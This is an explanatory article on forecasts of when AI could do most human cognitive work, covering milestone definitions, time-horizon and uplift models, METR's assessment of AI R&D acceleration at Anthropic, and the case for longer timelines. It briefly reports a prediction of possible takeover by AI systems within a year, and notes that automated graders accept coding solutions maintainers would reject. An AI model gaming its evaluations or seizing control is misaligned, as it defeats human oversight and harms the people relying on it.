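# When AI may do most human cognitive work, and which human skills would still matter

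## What "most cognitive work done by AI" means

Cognitive work is work a person can do by thinking and communicating, without physical action, which is roughly anything someone can do at a computer. Examples include writing software, drawing up accounts, planning an experiment and answering a customer's complaint. Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some of this work, and researchers, economists and professional forecasters disagree by decades about when it might do most of it. They also disagree about what would then be left for people to do, and whether people could still earn a living from their skills once machines had them too.

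Some of the disagreement over dates comes from differing definitions. Ajeya Cotra, who edits Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on the future of AI, wrote in 2026 that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the time until their median forecast (the date by which they think it is as likely as not to have arrived).

Even the boundary of cognitive work is imprecise, because few jobs are purely cognitive. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example that AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom. Forecasters therefore use proxies such as "remote jobs", "white-collar work" or "non-physical occupations". These all leave out the thinking that a nurse or an electrician does between physical actions.

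### Transformative AI: from impact to replacement

The broadest term in use is "transformative AI". In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. He was explaining the background to the funder Open Philanthropy's plan to make AI risk a major priority that year. He wanted a term based on AI's possible impact on the world, and he set aside debates such as whether a machine might have human-like consciousness.

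Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which any one of three developments would satisfy. First, AI might become able to do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that then drives such a transition. Second, it might become able to perform the tasks that account for most of the full-time jobs of 2016 or more than half of the world's wages, without human help and at roughly human cost. Third, an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might drive the transition itself. The concept therefore included replacing workers from the start, but only as one of three ways to meet the definition.

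The term was meant to be broad. As *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observed, rival terms such as "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) imply that we should mostly be concerned with systems that are human-like or very general. But a narrow system that sped up one important science could change the world just as much.

Later writers, especially economists, have treated one route to transformative AI, the replacement of human labour, as the whole definition. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) define it as AI that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans, and so could automate all labour if deployed. They also quote Karnofsky's definition as if it were equivalent, but the two differ. An AI that did only science, but set off a second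 industrial revolution by doing so, would meet Karnofsky's definition but not theirs. Their definition would also include an AI that could do every job but never left the laboratory, which Karnofsky's would exclude because it had no impact. The replacement definition is the useful one for questions about jobs and skills, as long as forecasts made under one definition aren't applied to the other.

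### The milestones side by side

Forecasters have tried to define the idea more precisely with narrower milestones. Two come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers with results reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Another comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. The rest come from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has since reworded them.

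| Milestone | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task, physical tasks included, better and more cheaply than human workers | Adoption; any advantage that lies in being human, such as eligibility for a jury |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | Whether anyone builds or buys them |
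| AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | A commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times human cost | Physical work; up to a tenth of the non-physical tasks in each job; whether AI is the cheaper option |
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | All work except coding, including the choice of what to build |
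| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would choose AI over a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI | All fields except AI research |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Physical work; whether enough computing power exists to run it everywhere |

The survey's combined forecasts put HLMI and FAOL 69 years apart, although the two seem equivalent because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. The time employers take to adopt the machines does not seem to explain the gap. For FAOL, AI Impacts asked when machines "could be built" for any occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy institute RAND, describes FAOL as including adoption time, but the survey's wording does not support that. The meaning of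 HLMI has also changed over time. In the older survey that Karnofsky relied on, it meant AI that could carry out most professions as well as a typical human, which is a far lower bar than doing every task.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition specifies the human baseline most carefully. It fixes human performance at its 2025 level, so the milestone does not get harder to reach as professionals improve with AI's help. Its cost limit is lenient, since a system that charged four times a lawyer's fee would qualify, though few clients would switch to it for routine work. The definition also lets AI fall short on up to 10% of the tasks in every occupation, so every job might still need a person if the rest of the work depends on those tasks. In practice, the panel itself decides whether the milestone has been reached, because the forecast question was when more than half of its members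 would agree that it had.

The coding and research milestones compare how much would be lost by removing the AI with how much would be lost by removing the people, and it is easy to read too much into them. In 2025 the AI Futures Project wrote that an automated coder replaces a project's entire coding staff. Its precise test was weaker, requiring that AI coders working alone, on 5% of the company's computing power, be as productive as human coders working without AI. By August 2026 the group had put this comparison into the headline definition, which is the version in the table. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls it "adequacy" when machines can just keep a field moving with no people in it, "parity" when removing the AI would hurt more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. An automated coder is AI at parity in coding. People may still be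 better at many parts of the job, and a company that kept its human coders might go faster than one that didn't.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI that can automate all white-collar work" as shorthand for top-expert-dominating AI, but the detailed test is again narrower. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the system must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once. It has to handle any tenth of those jobs using half of the country's AI computing power. A system that only just passed could therefore fill about a fifth of them with all of that computing power, and people would still do most remote jobs. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes the same distinction when it describes AI that could take over the remote research work of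 any given company, but not of every company, because there wouldn't be enough computing power.

### Able, cheaper, used

Any piece of work has three separate dates: when AI can do it, when AI does it for less than a person would charge, and when employers hand it over to AI. HLMI and FAOL include low cost in their definitions, while the coding and research milestones only limit how much computing power the AI can use. None of the six milestones requires widespread use. The capability date can also be hypothetical. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast when its milestones would arrive if AI developers went as fast as is technically feasible and no government slowed them.

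There is no single date when AI becomes cheaper than people, either. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, plots how good a result an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) and a person each achieve at different levels of spending. METR thinks that on most tasks today, the agent's results improve quickly and then level off as spending rises, while the person's keep improving. It calls the largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats people the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in METR's test case, a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. A sensible buyer would use the agent until its next 1% gain cost more than that, then switch to people. So in the same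 occupation and the same year, AI can be cheaper than people for a small fix but more expensive for a redesign.

The price of AI work should also include failed attempts. One measure that METR describes divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success, so a $10 attempt that works one time in four costs $40 per correct answer, not counting the cost of checking which attempt was correct. Where errors have serious consequences, the last few percentage points of reliability can be worth far more than the same gain at a lower level of reliability.

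In March 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of the tasks that AI could in theory speed up with the tasks for which people were using Claude at work. In computing and mathematical occupations, the figures were 94% and 33%. The gap is real, but both figures have limits. The 94% comes from judgements made in early 2023 about whether a language model could at least double the speed of a task, not whether it could do the task alone. The 33% covers only one company's products, and uses where a person stays involved count for only half. Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills at a pharmacy, which a model could speed up but which Anthropic had not seen Claude doing. Legal limits, special software and the need for a human check can all keep AI from being used for a task it could speed up.

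Slow adoption makes it hard to judge AI's capability from its effect on the economy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, built a test of realistic job tasks called GDPval. Its model GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on the test, but the wider economy barely changed. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* takes this as a sign that the test misses much of what jobs involve. That may well be right, but slow adoption would have produced the same result even if the test were good.

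How long adoption takes is disputed. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months. They also point out that AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will arrive, while economists usually forecast its effect on the economy, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" could both be true.

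### Two meanings of "most"

Suppose AI systems come to do nine times as much thinking as all of humanity does now, while people keep doing the same work as before. AI would then do 90% of the world's cognitive work, even though nobody had lost a job. The AI systems might do work that was previously too expensive, such as producing a thousand designs for every bridge or giving a second opinion on every medical scan.

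Suppose instead that AI takes over 90% of the tasks that people do today. This could happen with far less machine thinking in total, and it would upend almost every office job. People would have to move into the remaining 10%, find new tasks, or stop working. Someone who predicts that AI will do "most cognitive work" by a certain year may mean either situation, and the first could arrive well before the second.

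Percentages of this kind also assume that the contributions of people and machines add up to 100%, and usually they don't. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery. They would fall by 100% without people, because tractors can't run a farm on their own. Since the harvest needs both, there is no good answer to what share of farming the machines "do".

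The best-known definition of AGI, which OpenAI adopted, is similarly vague: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It leaves open which tasks qualify, and whether to count them by number, by hours or by the wages they earn. When the writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met this definition, Cotra was among those who disagreed, in a January 2026 Planned Obsolescence post that called for clearer milestones.

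### What makes a skill valuable

A skill has a market price when people want what it produces and few others can supply it. Both conditions are necessary. Few people can read a forgotten script, but most of them aren't paid for it because there is little demand. Demand for arithmetic is higher than ever, but almost nobody is paid to do sums because machines do them for almost nothing.

AI can therefore raise or lower the price of a skill. It *substitutes* for a skill when it supplies the same thing, and *complements* a skill when it makes that skill worth more. Both effects can apply to the same programmer. A coding model substitutes for the ability to write routine code, and it complements the ability to judge what is worth building, as long as the model is worse at judging that.

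Growiec and colleagues use a standard formula that shows how much hangs on the difference. Let H be the amount of human cognitive work, A the amount of machine cognitive work, and S the useful thinking that comes out of the two:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)A^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β is the weight on the human part, and ω (omega) describes how readily one kind of work replaces the other. Below zero they are complements; above zero, up to a maximum of one, they are substitutes. If pay follows contribution, people receive this fraction of everything spent on thinking:

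βH^ω / (βH^ω + (1 − β)A^ω)

If β is one half and machines do nine times as much as people, as in the example above, people receive 10% of the money when ω is 1, because a unit of machine thinking is as good as a unit of human thinking. They receive 90% when ω is −1, because human input limits output. The quantity of AI is the same in both cases. Adding more AI moves the human share towards zero in the first case and towards 100% in the second. Real economies contain both kinds of task, and Growiec and colleagues expect a transition in which some essential tasks still need a person while AI can do others alone.

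That fraction covers only the money spent on thinking. Economists more often track the *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to the owners of capital such as buildings, machines and computing power. Pay can rise even as the labour share falls. If the labour share halves from 60% to 30% while national income triples from 100 to 300, workers' earnings rise from 60 to 90. Economists' models differ on whether wages would hold up in this way.

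These calculations don't measure what a skill is worth to the person who has it. In chess, which Planned Obsolescence gives as its example of supremacy, a human partner is no help to a computer, and anyone who only wanted to make money by winning games would leave people out. People still learn chess because they like playing it. Someone who studies a language that software translates well can still talk to a grandmother without a device, and someone who understands statistics is harder to fool, whatever statisticians earn. Conversely, many people make good money from a skill they would happily never use again.

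## The case that it happens within a few years

Most people who expect AI to take over cognitive work by about 2030 base this on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. AI research is itself cognitive work, and AI already does part of it. They expect each improvement to speed up the research further, until AI can do it without people. Systems improving at that speed would soon master the rest of what people do at computers.

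The loop could fail in several places. AI might make researchers much faster without making progress much faster, because experiments need computing power as well as people. It might take over everything in research except choosing what to try. Or it might master AI research and still be poor at law or medicine. The step from AI research to other fields is the one that people who expect a longer wait dispute most.

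In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explained why he now accepts the argument. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he thought that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause. The AI Futures Project has quantified the argument, so most of the debate over dates is about its models.

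### Why AI research might be easy to automate

Patel's argument starts with mathematics. In 2023, he writes, language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in the field. Patel attributes this to great persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

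He also quotes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who finds very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians often want a proof because it helps them understand something, whereas an AI company will use a recipe that trains a better model even if nobody knows why it works. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Many researchers had already identified its main ingredient, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system that tried every combination of known ideas might have done so.

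The comparison is weaker for checking the work. A computer can check a proof quickly, but the only sure way to find out whether a training idea works in a large model is to train a large model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of a group of Claude agents that were assigned an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

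The evidence is much stronger for tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

Judgement about what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers chose a poor next step, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the two choices. It rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. This suggests that newer models are better at choosing next steps than older ones, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's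 researchers, because the test only used moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

Anthropic agrees that people still choose the problems, decide which results to trust and recognise dead ends. But it argues that most progress in AI is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If AI did all of that, each researcher could direct far more work, even if the AI never developed good judgement. Anthropic also describes a future in which the trend stalls because judgement doesn't improve with more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short, but it thinks this unlikely.

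### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Until mid-2026, most attempts to predict when AI will do most human cognitive work used time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR hired programmers and timed them on tasks, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One task, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, took people about eight hours. GPT-2, from 2019, could do only tasks that took people about two seconds, while GPT-5 could do tasks that took them about three hours.

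According to Anthropic, the horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has since doubled about every four. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024. Forecasters turn the trend into a date by deciding how long a horizon an automated coder would need and counting the doublings left to reach it.

The projected date depends heavily on the required success rate and the assumed doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only about 70 minutes at 80%. Getting from 70 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes nearly 11 doublings. The horizon would reach that length in September 2029 if each doubling takes four months, or in 2032 if each takes seven.

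*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much the target depends on judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years. He cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A constant doubling time would put the date more than a year later than mid-2028, so his forecast also relies on the trend speeding up.

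Four months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. A person who can do a one-year project can usually also do a two-year one, so a model's horizon might rise sharply once it has the right skills, and forecasters disagree strongly about how much to allow for this. Horizons are also getting harder to measure. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure too.

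The faster trend may not last, either. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been moving computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward, and growth from that shift must slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total.

### The uplift model

The August update's preferred method replaces task length with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1x means AI is no help, so the authors track the gain, which is uplift minus 1, and assume it doubles at a steady rate. The simple version of the model uses three numbers, for which Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder.

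The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Along the way uplift reaches 3x after five months, 5x after ten, 9x after fifteen and 17x after twenty. It passes 20x in May 2028. Changing the inputs one or two at a time gives these dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
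| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 1.3x | 5 months | 20x | February 2029 |
| 2x | 8 months | 20x | June 2029 |
| 2x | 12 months | 20x | November 2030 |
| 1.3x | 12 months | 20x | August 2032 |

The threshold is the most speculative of the three numbers, but raising it from 20x to 32x, the figure in the group's full model, adds only four months to the forecast. The doubling time matters most, because the calculation multiplies any error in it by four or more.

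Kokotajlo's estimate of a five-month doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was further ahead than Anthropic's long-term trend predicted. Kokotajlo then raised it to five, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

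He concedes that the staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this wouldn't affect the doubling time unless the bias was growing. That is right if people always overstate the gain by the same proportion. But the starting figure is so small that a slight error in it matters. If the true uplift at the start had been 1.5x, the gain would have risen sixfold over the seven months instead of twelvefold.

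Experiments have found much smaller effects than surveys. In METR's first trial, with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part in a second trial because they didn't want to work without AI. This probably excluded the people AI helped most. Kokotajlo cites an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x from the second trial and treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound.

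In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and cited earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic was using the survey to argue that its models were not close to automating research, but the same faults weaken such surveys when forecasters use them to argue the opposite.

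The three authors combined uplift with time horizons and company revenue, using the same model and data, but their August forecasts still differed widely. Kokotajlo's median date for the arrival of the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. The dates by which they were 90% confident it would arrive were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

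### What METR found at Anthropic

In November, evidence from inside a leading company changed these forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and whether AI was the cause.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a small METR team, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, studied Anthropic from inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the study. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that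 member's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

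Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4x. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%, but thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. The pace of progress has jumped before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A doubling of the pace alone is therefore weak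 evidence that recursive self-improvement has begun, and the argument also depends on METR's judgement about the cause.

The public cannot check that judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted details of the possible bottlenecks.

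METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers told METR of "signs of life". This finding helps in interpreting a figure that Anthropic published in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which set out to track how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Claude "led" more than 26% of that work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Patel. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) also reported the August figure. The rise is a poor guide to how soon Claude could lead the rest, because a company can hand over a quarter of its tasks quickly if it starts with the ones that are easiest to specify.

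Some forecasters extrapolate from current trends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the last tenth of the work is no harder to hand over to AI than the first tenth.

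Anthropic's safety rules include thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### The November revision

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward. Lifland and colleagues calculated that if the pace of progress has doubled and 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, then AI alone has sped progress up by about 1.7x (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74). That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario in which AI takes over research very quickly. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

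All of the authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that outperforms top human experts before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, although the authors urgently call for a pause or slowdown.

They used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher might arrive. One tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Another is a simplified model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that software improvements can keep leading to further improvements without more hardware.

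| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels keep rising | Late 2027 |
| Each point on the capabilities index keeps adding more uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
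| Full AI Futures Model, using only runs that match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of the methods behind these dates draw on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself, so the agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. If the acceleration at Anthropic is smaller than METR believes, several of the dates would move later.

The last method calls for particular caution. The authors ran their old model many times and kept the runs in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7x by November 2026. Those runs were rare, so either events have taken an unlikely course, the model was wrong, or METR's estimate is too high. Filtering the runs can't show which of these is true. When the authors kept only the runs that also had a speed-up of just 1.2x in May, the predicted date moved later. They tried to find what the model got wrong but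 reached no firm conclusion.

Mowshowitz, a sympathetic reader, is more cautious. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### The dispute over the cause

AI must speed up researchers by much more than 2x to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

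A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must improve three times as fast to contribute the other three. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x.

Better algorithms in turn require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, research labour has to speed up by 4x to 9x, the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final guess is about 10x. She points out that Anthropic's staff report about 12x.

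A 10x productivity uplift would be enormous. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, even a 4x uplift would require AI to be as useful as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, including time for meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post described that as very unlikely in the spring of 2026.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the explanation is wrong, although he had earlier written a guide to METR's report that largely endorsed it. His main objection is that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. In a model by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental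 compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by 1.24x, even if AI's contribution stays the same.

Tadepalli also distrusts the 12x figure, which comes from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji. METR treats them as very loose evidence. He shows that even a 7x uplift would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. His calculation assumes that working seven times as fast is equivalent to having about fifty times as many staff, because people in large teams slow each other down. On the same assumption, a 12x uplift would raise the 98% to more than 99%, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions by itself.

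When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that either answer implies a labour uplift of about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress only 1.10x to 1.12x.

The comparison with 12x isn't quite fair, since OpenAI's researchers were comparing new AI with GPT-5.2, already a capable coding model, and Anthropic's were comparing it with no AI. But GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, soon after the acceleration that METR measured began, so comparing with it is a reasonable way to estimate how much AI has added since then, at least at OpenAI.

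Tadepalli's estimates don't amount to a doubling either. Speed-ups of 1.24x from experimental compute and 1.12x from AI labour multiply to about 1.4x. That happens to match METR's estimate when it included all developers, and it falls within the range METR considers plausible. So if Tadepalli is right about the causes, the acceleration is probably smaller than 2x, unless experimental compute has grown much faster than he supposes. He expects, however, that the true labour uplift is somewhat higher than the OpenAI answers imply.

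Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals in public models during 2026, although its reported level of research automation looks closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. If AI-assisted research were already decisive, the company with the best internal AI should have widened its lead. He accepts that DeepMind may still be behind on models it hasn't released.

The AI Futures Project anticipates part of this challenge in its November post, warning that staff reports of uplift may be too optimistic. Its straight-line extrapolation of research taste doesn't depend on those reports. It predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if the recent pace continues, whatever caused that pace.

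The cause still affects whether the pace can continue. If AI labour produced most of the acceleration, each better model should speed up work on the next one. If compute for experiments produced much of it, Anthropic would have to keep expanding that compute faster than its old trend, which is possible only while it can buy more chips or take them from other uses.

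## The case that it takes decades

Most people who expect a longer wait accept that AI is improving quickly and that it speeds up AI research, but they doubt that this will soon lead to systems that can do all other cognitive work too. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is one of them. In a November 2026 debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, hosted by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would be better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040, and expert panels have given later dates.

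Four arguments support forecasts like his. The first three are that skill at AI research may not carry over to other work, that today's models learn poorly on the job, and that computing power may limit research however many AI researchers there are. Each of these would delay the date when AI can do most cognitive work. The fourth is that organisations are slow to adopt new tools, which would mostly delay the date when they use AI for this work.

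### From AI research to everything else

In the AI Futures Project's model, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI is one more milestone in AI research. Tadepalli points out that people who expect a long wait usually reject this assumption. They think progress in other fields depends on things outside the AI company, such as data that someone has to collect. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered only the automation of AI research, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds their objection plausible but hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

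*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) starts from the observation that models get good at the tasks they are trained on. They can be trained on programming because code is text, and the internet holds an enormous amount of it. For most other work, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of people doing the job. Reed compares training on this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

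Reed argues that the usual answer, that future models will learn from much less data, is no help where the relevant data doesn't exist at all. Nobody has recorded, step by step, how thousands of people closed a funding round or negotiated with an armed group. He guesses that if there had never been an internet, progress in AI coding would have required tens of billions of hours of human labour.

He doesn't think simulation would solve the problem either. An AI that practises management inside a data centre can't check whether it is getting better at managing or only at passing its own tests. Even in software, he notes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. Some data exists only once real customers have chosen between real products, so even a brilliant simulator couldn't supply it.

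*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research group Forethought, gives the best reply. It distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the same learning method, AlphaZero, mastered both. The transformer was designed for text and also works for images, sound and robot control. So automated AI researchers would need to find a method that could learn law from about as much experience as a lawyer gets, rather than build a model that already understood law. Forethought expects them to find one during a "software intelligence explosion", a period when AI improves AI software very rapidly without much extra hardware.

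Someone would still have to gather the experience. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each job within four months. Many companies would refuse because their data gives them an edge over competitors. But an AI company could offer to train a version for one firm's use alone, and once one firm in an industry accepted, its rivals would find it hard to refuse. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion.

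The 300 years would be made up of many recordings, none longer than four months, but a manager may need two years to find out that hiring someone was a mistake. Company archives could show how some of these decisions turned out. Where they don't, a better learning method can't make the outcomes arrive sooner.

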